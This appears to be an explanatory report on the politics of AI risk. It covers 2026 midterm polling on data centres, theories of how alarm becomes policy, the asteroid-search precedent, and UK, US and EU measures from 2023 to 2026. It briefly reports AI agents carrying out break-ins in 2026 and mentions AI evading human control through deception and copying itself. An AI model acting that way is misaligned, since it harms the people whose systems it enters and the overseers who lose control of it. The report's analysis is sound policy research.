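| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | 56% | NBC News exit poll |
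| AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% | AP Voter Poll |
| Candidates' positions on data centres had "a lot" or "some" influence | 57% | TrueDot.ai, first half of sample |
| Candidates' positions had an influence, after a yes-or-no question | 33% | TrueDot.ai, second half of sample |
| Data centres were the most important issue | 3% | TrueDot.ai, whole sample |
| AI drove the vote | 1% | Cygnal |

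Voters in the NBC poll could call as many issues important as they liked, and many chose several. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of them, the cost of living for 89% and the war in Iran for 74%. AI and data centres came well behind, although the magazine Reason based its headline, *It was a data center election after all* (2026), on their high percentages.

The polling firm TrueDot.ai showed how much question wording matters by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had any influence, then asked only those who said yes how much. The share reporting an influence was 57% in the first half and 33% in the second. Lundry's explanation is that many people will say an issue had some influence if asked how much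 it mattered, but will say it had none if given that option.

OpenAI, which paid for the TrueDot survey, wants to build data centres and would probably like politicians to believe that these lose them few votes. But respondents were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the sponsorship can't easily explain the gap between the two halves. Cygnal, a Republican firm, also found AI at the bottom of the list in its post-election poll. Climate Power, a campaign group on the other side, publicised an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage shows which party voters prefer on the issue, but they may still have based their votes on other issues.

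Republicans are a good test of how much voters cared about data centres, because they often disagreed with their party on the issue. Most opposed a data centre in their area, yet they "predominantly voted for Republican candidates" (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). For most of these voters, the issue wasn't important enough to make them switch parties.

Opposition to data centres may still have affected close races. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, and some people may have turned against data centres because a candidate they liked did so first. In Ohio, the Democrat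 Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by about five points. If 3% of voters had switched to him from his opponent over this issue, the margin would have moved by six points (own calculation), but nobody has shown that so many did.

### Power bills, jobs or fear of AI?

None of the election questions in the table asked about extinction, so the best evidence on motives comes from the reasons people gave for disliking data centres. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. In the August survey, which let people answer in their own words, environmental damage came first with 28%, followed by quality of life with 15%, distrust of AI and its makers with 13%, and utility costs with 10%.

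The two surveys differ on how much bills matter, perhaps because a list reminds people of reasons they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Their results on AI itself are closer, with roughly one person in seven giving it as a reason in each survey. That group includes people worried about jobs, privacy or untested products, so the number who had extinction in mind must be smaller.

People also object more strongly the closer a data centre is to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres, 40% opposed them in the country as a whole, 52% in their state and 65% in their own town. Someone whose main fear was superintelligence would have no reason to mind a data centre down the road more than one in another state, because either could produce the same dangerous system. Many of the local measures described in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)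 also fit this pattern. They capped the electricity a site could use, typically at 25 megawatts, or stopped construction for a limited time, such as 180 days, so a developer could comply by building somewhere else.

Voters were worried about more than their bills. CBS News found that most voters believed AI did more harm than good, and that these were the voters who opposed data centres nearby. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and complained that nobody worked in them, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would destroy the careers they had just started. He thought voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

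That feeling overlaps with what people who fear extinction say, and the industry's warnings may have strengthened it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same *Newsweek* discussion that AI executives had added to public anxiety by warning about job losses and other risks. But a legislator can respond to most of these voters by protecting household electricity rates or giving towns a say over new buildings, without doing anything about superintelligence.

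## By what steps does alarm become government action?

Public alarm can draw a government's attention to a danger, but passing a law also requires a workable proposal and enough officials willing to adopt it. Political scientists can usually explain afterwards why one alarm led to action and another faded, but they are much worse at predicting which alarms will lead to action. The search for dangerous asteroids is probably the clearest case of a permanent government programme to address an extinction risk, and it had advantages that efforts to address AI risk mostly lack.

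### Getting attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn why some changed what governments worked on. He counts an event as potentially focusing if it is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. It must also affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at about the same time. Such an event is only "potentially" focusing because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get.

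Most bad news about AI doesn't fit this definition. Rising expert estimates of the risk are what researchers call indicators, measurements that show a problem slowly getting worse, and indicators alone often fail to move officials. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) argues that even Covid-19 was not a classic focusing event, since it spread over months, struck everywhere and didn't surprise experts. It still took over the agenda of the US Congress, but a year into the pandemic the paper found little sign that the government had learned lessons for the next one.

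The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 come closer to the definition because they were sudden and had identifiable victims, though they were more direct evidence of a computer security problem than of extinction risk. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events seldom lead to new policy, which usually follows a build-up of experience. The similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google over the following two months may therefore have mattered more than the first would have alone.

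Alarm can also spread without much new information. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) start from the finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Talking about a danger therefore makes it seem more likely, which leads people to talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. Some people join in because they assume others know more than they do, and some because they want approval or fear looking foolish. Activists, companies and officials who understand how cascades work can try to start one.

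A simple model from economics shows how sensible people can all reach the same wrong conclusion. In the model, people decide one after another whether a danger is real. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier people decided but not their clues. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even if her own clue points the other way, because it is two clues against one. Everyone after her should do the same for the same reason. About one group in five will settle on the wrong answer, however large the group is, while a majority vote among 100 people who had judged separately would almost never be wrong (own calculation). A long list of signatures on a warning about AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the signatories were partly relying on one another.

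Social pressure can hide a fear as well as spread it. Many of Jacob Coxon's colleagues had apparently discussed the danger privately before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Some of them may have kept quiet in public to protect their careers, and some people who doubted the danger may have kept quiet after he resigned. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell how much people's beliefs changed and how much only their willingness to speak did.

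A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They still want to protect civil servants from sudden public pressure by making more use of peer review and cost-benefit analysis and by creating a public database of scientific information about risks. Sunstein developed this approach further in later work, and Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) criticised it in *Fear of Democracy*. They think disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides disagreement over values. Disputes about AI also involve values. Some voters in the last section's focus groups disliked data centres because nobody seemed to work in them, and better statistics would not have answered that complaint.

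### Reaching the agenda

Many issues get public attention but little of officials' time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained which issues reach the government's agenda by describing three "streams" that run through a government more or less independently. In the problem stream, people try to get a condition recognised as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood.

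A policy window opens when the three come together, so that officials care about a problem, have a ready proposal and see some advantage in adopting it. Kingdon built on a 1972 theory that pictured an organisation as a garbage can into which people throw problems and answers. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the theory's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". People can do this in good faith, as when an official who has spent ten years on a plan for inspecting laboratories brings it up after a laboratory accident.

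Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied the same process over decades. In their punctuated equilibrium theory, policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes sharply. Legislators can follow only a few issues, so they leave most of the others to small groups of specialists, officials and companies, who tend to keep things as they are. When an issue attracts wider attention, usually because of bad news, outsiders get involved and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. US budgets show this pattern, with many tiny changes from year to year, a few enormous ones and fewer moderate ones than in a bell curve.

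*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, attributes most of the pattern to institutional friction, the votes, reviews and procedures between a public demand and an official act. More friction makes long inaction more likely and the eventual change larger. So a legislature that has done nothing about AI for several years could still pass a sweeping law within months. The theory cannot be used to predict when such a law would pass or whether it would be good.

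### From agenda to decision

Efforts at this point usually fail because of timing. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that many policy windows open but most close unused, because attention moves on before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. Advocates who want to use a crisis therefore need a proposal ready beforehand. Conservatives had wanted much of what was in the Patriot Act for years before Congress passed it, within weeks of the September 11 attacks.

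Kingdon uses the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who connect proposals to problems. They may be legislators, officials, campaigners or academics, and they put time and reputation into an idea in the hope that it will be adopted. Networks of experts can help them. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that governments facing a technical question rely heavily on "epistemic communities", groups of recognised experts who agree on what causes a problem and roughly what to do about it. AI has many well-known experts, but they disagree on both points.

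Disasters tend to multiply explanations, Birkland (2019) found in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. In it, he withdrew his earlier view that a disaster would largely settle such arguments by exposing the cause of the problem. The September 11 hijackers got weapons past airport screening and broke into unlocked cockpits, yet the attacks revived almost every existing idea about aviation security. An AI accident would probably do the same. One senator might cite it as a case for a ban, another for tougher liability and a third for keeping chips out of China.

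Opponents have an easier task because they only need to stop a bill once. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change, and argues that change becomes harder as veto players grow more numerous and disagree more. A US bill normally has to get through committees and both chambers of Congress, win 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and avoid a presidential veto. Courts may then strike it down.

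A law's chances of passing also depend on who pays for it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson pointed out that a law is hardest to pass when its benefits are spread over everyone and its costs fall on a few. Those few have a strong reason to fight it, and hardly anyone else has much reason to defend it. A ban on superintelligence is an extreme example. Its supporters think it would benefit everyone, but the immediate losers would be a handful of very rich companies and their investors.

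### How alarm fades

Delay usually favours opponents of government action. In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. First, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then brings public alarm and enthusiasm for solving the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, and finally the problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

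Downs thought this happens to problems that harm only a minority, that arise from arrangements which benefit the majority or a powerful few, and that are no longer exciting to hear about. AI seems to meet the first two conditions, but it may take longer than most problems to meet the third, because new models keep making news.

Birkland argues that defenders of the existing rules know about this decline and can plan for it. They call for careful study, warn against acting in anger, and wait. Birkland looks for an event's effects in the two years after it, though some fade much sooner. Serious critics of a bad bill may also ask for delay, so a request for more time does not prove stalling.

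The cycle can leave lasting results. Downs observed that agencies and programmes founded during the period of alarm usually survive and continue to have some effect. DeLeo and colleagues cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill broke a long deadlock. They also warn that many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes, without any examination of what went wrong.

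### What do officials think about catastrophic risks?

These theories mostly describe governments from outside. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws instead on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies and civil society groups. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and the obstacles to governing them well.

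The two researchers sorted the answers into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government. Interviewees were sceptical that existing arrangements could cope, and several expected governments to improve them only after a disaster. One government adviser made this prediction about pandemics in late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 spread. The realism theme covered the obstacles of national interest, competition and short political horizons. But many interviewees also believed that individuals could influence policy by choosing the right words at the right moment, and several placed more hope in scientists, funders and professional standards than in governments.

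People in the study set catastrophic risks aside for ordinary reasons, and hardly anyone did so because they had examined the arguments and found them wrong. One former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" who can think only about whatever comes next. A senior epidemiologist said that preparedness struggles to get steady funding because budget-makers treat emergencies as exceptional. Finance ministries want to know what return they will get, and health officials have no standard way to tell them. International officials follow their mandates and the daily news. When asked about distant threats, some interviewees quickly turned to smaller problems they knew how to solve.

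The subject can also be embarrassing. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and recommended a duller phrase, "tail end risk mitigation". Another looked forward to telling a general about his work without being taken for "a doomsday prepper". Social pressure of this kind can keep a cascade from starting.

One story suggests that a government can act without any public alarm. An interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of the subject deserved attention and helped the aide change a few words in a directive. A significant sum then went to ethics research. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

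Nathan and Hyams conclude that some of the neglect is almost accidental, and that officials can reduce it by using familiar language. Other obstacles come from competition between states or from elections, and overcoming them probably requires voters to care. This leaves advocates with an awkward choice, because words like "extinction" may help raise public concern but put off the officials who would write the policy.

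The study's sixteen interviewees cannot represent officials in general. The researchers found them partly through trusted contacts, and not all of them worked on catastrophic risks. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released, so the embarrassment may have lessened since then, though the pressures of time and money probably have not.

### Declaring a threat to survival

Leaders sometimes try to skip the ordinary steps through securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in 1998. A speaker claims that something that must survive, such as a nation, faces an urgent danger. If the audience is persuaded, the government can do things people would normally oppose, such as acting in secret or bypassing the legislature. The theory concerns how people talk and respond,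 and it applies whether or not the danger is real. Bernie Sanders attempted something like this when he called AI a national emergency, although the ban he wants would go through Congress as an ordinary bill.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. They distinguished talk of threats from talk of risks, and both from ordinary political talk.

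| How a text presents AI | What this tends to justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A threat, usually with a named enemy | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI |
| A risk, without a clear enemy | Precautionary rules and safety margins | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| An ordinary political issue | Compromise between safety and other goals | A 2024 State Department statement on AI and development |

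The two researchers labelled passages by subject and counted the labels. In the commission's report, which refers to China 696 times, 10.67% of the labels were for militarisation and 3.34% for regulation. In Biden's order, 1.60% were for militarisation and 20.32% for regulation. These figures describe the two documents fairly, but they partly reflect the documents' purposes, since a national security commission could hardly avoid military subjects. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The article treats the one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based because it mentions extinction and nuclear war, but the statement included no call for exceptional measures and also mentioned pandemics, which governments mostly handle through ordinary public health agencies.

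Securitisation can bring speed, money and the attention of powerful officials. Measures that a state takes for its own safety may also protect others. In the article's example, a government that screens synthetic DNA orders because it fears a biological attack at home makes such attacks harder everywhere. Requiring American companies to guard their models against Chinese theft could likewise keep those models from terrorists.

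Emergency powers can do serious harm. They may outlast the emergency, and a government may use the threat as an excuse to expand surveillance or its own power. With AI, the response may also make the original danger worse. People who warn of extinction want to protect humanity as a whole, an aim known in the theory as macrosecuritisation, but national security agencies exist to protect one country from others. A warning about extinction can therefore become an argument for building AI before other countries do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

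Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation, on which the article relies, found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason past attempts to rally states against threats to all humanity failed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer governments to treat AI as a risk and eventually as a normal subject of regulation. They point out that the reporting duties in Biden's order resembled standard practice in medicine and aviation and did not need an emergency to justify them. This is good advice for milder measures, but it is less helpful to someone who believes only a worldwide halt would work, since the article accepts that government control of every powerful system would probably require securitisation first.

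### How asteroids won a permanent programme

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay with far more than the usual amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The hypothesis gave scientists a real example of the danger from asteroid impacts, but governments did very little about it for the next decade.

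In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed within about 700,000 kilometres of Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. Members of the House of Representatives asked NASA to study how to find such objects. The resulting Spaceguard report of 1992 proposed six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, the telescopes would find more than 90% of the asteroids over one kilometre wide that come near Earth. An impact of that size might ruin harvests around the world and kill a large share of humanity, though it is unlikely to kill everyone.

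NASA did not build the network. Many people found the subject funny, and a separate workshop on using nuclear weapons against asteroids further hurt the proposal's chances. But the astronomers now had a plan with a cost estimate, and an ally in George Brown, the California congressman who chaired the House science committee. Brown was a good example of a policy entrepreneur.

In July 1994 the fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. This was an odd focusing event, because astronomers had predicted it more than a year ahead and it hurt nobody, but it showed the public that such collisions still happen. On 20 July, while fragments were still falling, Brown's committee approved language directing NASA to catalogue the large asteroids and comets within ten years. NASA then set up a group led by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers,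 to plan the search.

NASA still took four more years to commit to the programme. In May 1998 it told Congress that it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over one kilometre within a decade. Astronomers had caused a brief scare that March about an asteroid due to pass in 2028, and two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer. The search was also cheaper by then, because astronomers could borrow telescopes and electronic detectors developed for the US Air Force. In 2005 Congress passed an act, named after Brown, that gave NASA the harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres by the end of 2020. An asteroid of that size could destroy a large city or devastate a region.

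NASA met the first goal around 2010, slightly late. It missed the second by a wide margin. Congress had set the deadline without providing enough money to meet it, as NASA said in 2007. By 2025 astronomers had found about 11,000 of an estimated 25,000 asteroids over 140 metres, or roughly 45%. NASA plans a 2027 launch for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope meant to find most of the rest.

NASA's budget for the work rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 and $150 million in 2019. Part of the growth followed another focusing event, the February 2013 explosion of an undetected 20-metre asteroid over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, which injured about 1,500 people. Some of the later money paid for the DART mission, which hit a small asteroid with a spacecraft in 2022 and changed its orbit. The 2019 budget came to less than 50 cents per American (own calculation).

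This risk got a standing programme partly because the programme cost little and partly because scientists could measure the risk. In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison used craters and counts of known objects to estimate in *Nature* that an asteroid or comet about two kilometres wide had a one in 10,000 chance of hitting Earth in the next century. A search could show whether any of the asteroids it found was on course to hit. If astronomers find 95% of the large ones and none is heading for Earth, the remaining chance of being hit by an asteroid that size falls to about one in 200,000 (own calculation). Searching therefore provided most of the reassurance, and Congress could check its progress every year.

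No organised group stood to lose from the programme, either. It paid astronomers, cost taxpayers very little, and took nothing from any industry. The main obstacles were ridicule and NASA's reluctance to spend its budget on a search instead of other science. Proposals that could have created opponents, such as putting nuclear weapons in space, were not adopted. Even with these advantages, it took 18 years to get from the dinosaur hypothesis to a firm goal for the search.

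### What would this mean for AI?

Like the asteroid search, AI safety research is cheap by government standards, provides work for scientists and takes little from anyone. Public institutes that study and test models have much the same appeal, and Britain founded one around the time of its 2023 summit. These theories suggest that such institutes will be among the easiest things to win from government and may well survive when public interest falls.

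The resemblance to asteroids is weaker for stronger measures. A licensing requirement or a pause would impose large costs on companies that can afford to fight it. Experts disagree about the size of the risk, and a good test result for one AI model is weak evidence about the next, whereas the orbit of a large asteroid usually stays predictable for decades. There is also no clear point at which the work would be finished, because nobody can count the dangerous AI systems that remain to be found. The theories suggest that a ban would fail unless an event was shocking enough to divide the industry or change what voters care about most.

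A law passed after an accident is likely to deal mainly with the kind of accident that happened. A serious cyberattack, for example, would probably lead to rules on cybersecurity. People worried about extinction could benefit if their proposal also met that need, such as by requiring outside tests for both hacking and loss of control. A proposal that addressed only extinction would do little to help an official who had to respond to the attack.

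There are reasons to doubt these predictions. Birkland calls his own theory "retrodictive" because researchers can tell how focusing an event was only from what followed. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness. Almost any outcome fits it, because one can say that the three streams met if a law passes and that they did not if it fails. According to the International Public Policy Association, researchers who met in Dublin in 2024 still wanted colleagues to test the theory's hypotheses and agree on how to measure its main terms. The evidence is also uneven, since scholars tend to study disasters that got a lot of attention, and much of the best-known work covers the United States.

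The forecasts about what kind of measure will pass seem more reliable than forecasts about when, because they rest on facts that anyone can check before a crisis: who pays, who can block a bill and whether a draft exists. The timing depends on an accident that nobody can predict.

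## What did the warnings of 2023 change in governments, and what lasted?

The open letters of 2023 appeared before any AI system had caused a disaster, so that year is a useful test of whether warnings can move governments without one. By December, Britain had hosted an international summit and founded an institute to test AI models, President Biden had ordered developers to report on their largest models, and European legislators had agreed on extra duties for the most powerful systems. Talk of extinction had its greatest effect in Britain. In Washington and Brussels it mostly added to work officials had already begun.

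The European duties and the British institute still exist. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Britain has yet to pass the law on powerful AI that its government promised in 2024.

### Britain changes its mind

British politicians had heard about dangerous superintelligence long before 2023 but had mostly set it aside. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". A year later Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), Johnson's government settled on an approach in which existing regulators would supervise particular uses of AI with a light touch and nobody would regulate the models themselves. Anderljung had argued for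 rules on frontier models in 2023, so he knows this history well but is not a neutral observer.

Rishi Sunak's government kept its light-touch approach to regulation in its white paper of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Ministers acknowledged that such models might change things but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action". They mentioned existential risk only briefly, as something improbable. They also set aside £100 million for a taskforce to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses to use them.

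At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who had put money into Anthropic, signed it. In April he wrote in the *Financial Times* that a race to "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May. That month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak, discussed existential risk with him and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit.

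Sunak announced the summit in June and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which shifted from building up British AI to studying the dangers of AI. Its early partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Matt Clifford was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. When the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned him afterwards, it heard that his company, Entrepreneur First, invests in people starting technology businesses. Much of the advice therefore came from a small circle with close ties to the companies or to groups worried about extinction.

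The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak wanted governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. He largely succeeded. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included the United States and China, although some Conservatives had opposed inviting Beijing. The declaration did not mention extinction or impose legal obligations, but the signatories agreed to hold more summits and commission a regular scientific report on AI risks.

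Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, to test advanced models and warn officials about what those models could do. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a separate American institute at the summit, according to *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023).

### Was it fear of extinction or ChatGPT?

Sarah Cheung, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, concludes in *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) that British policymakers changed their approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the presentation of AI as a threat to humanity. The order of events supports her. Ministers already knew about ChatGPT when they wrote the white paper, so ChatGPT's release cannot by itself explain why their priorities were so different three months later. The letters, Hogarth's article and the meeting with the company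 heads all came during those three months or only days before them.

Other causes are hard to rule out, though, and Cheung used methods designed to find the influence of ideas. PRIO's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* gives more weight to ChatGPT itself and to officials' dealings with Silicon Valley, which together tied AI to national security. OpenAI had also released GPT-4, a much stronger model, two weeks before the white paper, so ministers may still have been catching up with the technology. Sunak wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit, and the Lords committee had proposed a London summit on AI ethics in 2018. The taskforce's £100 million was originally industrial policy. The warnings probably did not create the money or the ambition, but they strongly influenced how Sunak used both.

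They did not persuade him to regulate. Shortly before the summit, he complained that only the companies were testing their models, and said governments should not let them mark "their own homework". But he also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but it did not propose any.

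### A reporting duty in the United States

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the US Senate's best-known hearing on AI, on 16 May 2023, by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and suggested an agency to license the most capable models. Blumenthal brought up Altman's 2015 warning about a threat to the continued existence of humanity, but said Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied by talking about jobs.

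In July, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell came closer to addressing extinction directly when they testified to the same subcommittee about biological weapons and loss of control. In September, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system, which Congress did not adopt.

Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit. The order required developers to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. No general-purpose model had yet reached 10²⁶, so the order was aimed at the next generation. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information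 from industry for national defence. He did not claim any power to block a model's release.

The order clearly reflected the arguments about catastrophic risk. It listed dangers that such models might pose, including help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, heavily shaped the order. RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy, the funder of AI safety work. If the claim is right, RAND's influence may help explain the reporting duty.

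It doesn't explain the rest of the order, most of which concerned discrimination, privacy, jobs and American leadership in AI. American officials were also treating advanced AI as a security matter before ChatGPT or the letters came out. They restricted sales of the best chips to China in October 2022.

Critics sometimes exaggerate how fully Washington accepted the fear of extinction. Castro objects in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* that Vice President Kamala Harris, who spoke in London during the summit, warned without caveats of threats to "the very existence of humanity". But in the same speech she asked whether AI wasn't also an existential threat to an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. ITPro Today had noted before the summit opened that Sunak talked about doomsday scenarios far more than the White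 House did.

### How the largest models got into the AI Act

The European Union was already writing a law when the warnings came. The European Commission, its executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Kayser-Bril points out that the Commission's documents from that year did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. A law organised by use had no obvious place for ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose systems, and negotiators later added a second tier for models with "systemic risk". They presumed that a model belonged in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which was true of only a handful of models at the time.

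A threshold based on computing power exempts most companies, because only a few can afford to train models that large. It also becomes outdated quickly. Ritchie and colleagues report that the computing power used for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would go from the European threshold to the American one, ten times higher, in about 20 months (own calculation).

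The tier almost disappeared at the end of the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany hoped their young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American ones. Negotiators kept the tier in the deal they reached on 8 December, and Parliament passed the Act the following March.

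Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

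ChatGPT and the unfinished law would probably have led to some rules for general-purpose models even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The warnings had more influence on the second tier. The Act's introductory text lists problems of human control and models that copy themselves as examples of systemic risk. The second tier also gave the largest companies more to do, which makes it harder to believe that extinction talk simply helped them escape regulation, as Kayser-Bril suspects.

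### Five weeks in early 2025

The politics changed quickly at the start of 2025. On 13 January Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister who had defeated Sunak the previous July, launched a plan to spread AI through the economy. Starmer (2025), in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, called AI the "defining opportunity of our generation" and described how it had helped doctors treat a prison officer's stroke. A week later Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the duty permanent but had not finalized it.

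In February world leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, set out a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

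The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. China signed it, though it had not signed the declaration from the second summit, in Seoul. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats the British refusal as part of a turn away from safety and towards Washington's priorities. That may be right, but the British government said at the time that the text dealt too little with national security and practical governance, an objection that someone worried about catastrophe could also have made.

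Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa argues that both now work only on security, meaning protection from attackers, and neglect a wider range of harms. She notes that the British institute removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public materials, and that a minister questioned whether its staff should study bias at all. Britain and the United States also proposed renaming the international network of institutes, but its other members refused.

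Her account is persuasive about discrimination and other social harms but too sweeping about loss of control. The British institute kept studying that danger under its new name and wrote to the prime minister about it in November 2026.

### The British law that never came

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle had called Sunak an "inaction man" for failing to do this. As technology secretary, Kyle said some of these companies outspent the British state on innovation and ministers should show "a bit of sense of humility" when dealing with them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest the government may have feared losing investment, especially from the United States.

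The delay annoyed people with different aims. In December 2025, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on the Labour news site LabourList, blamed "competing priorities" for the delay and called for a law against pursuing superintelligence. The next month, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that uncertainty about future rules was bad for business (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

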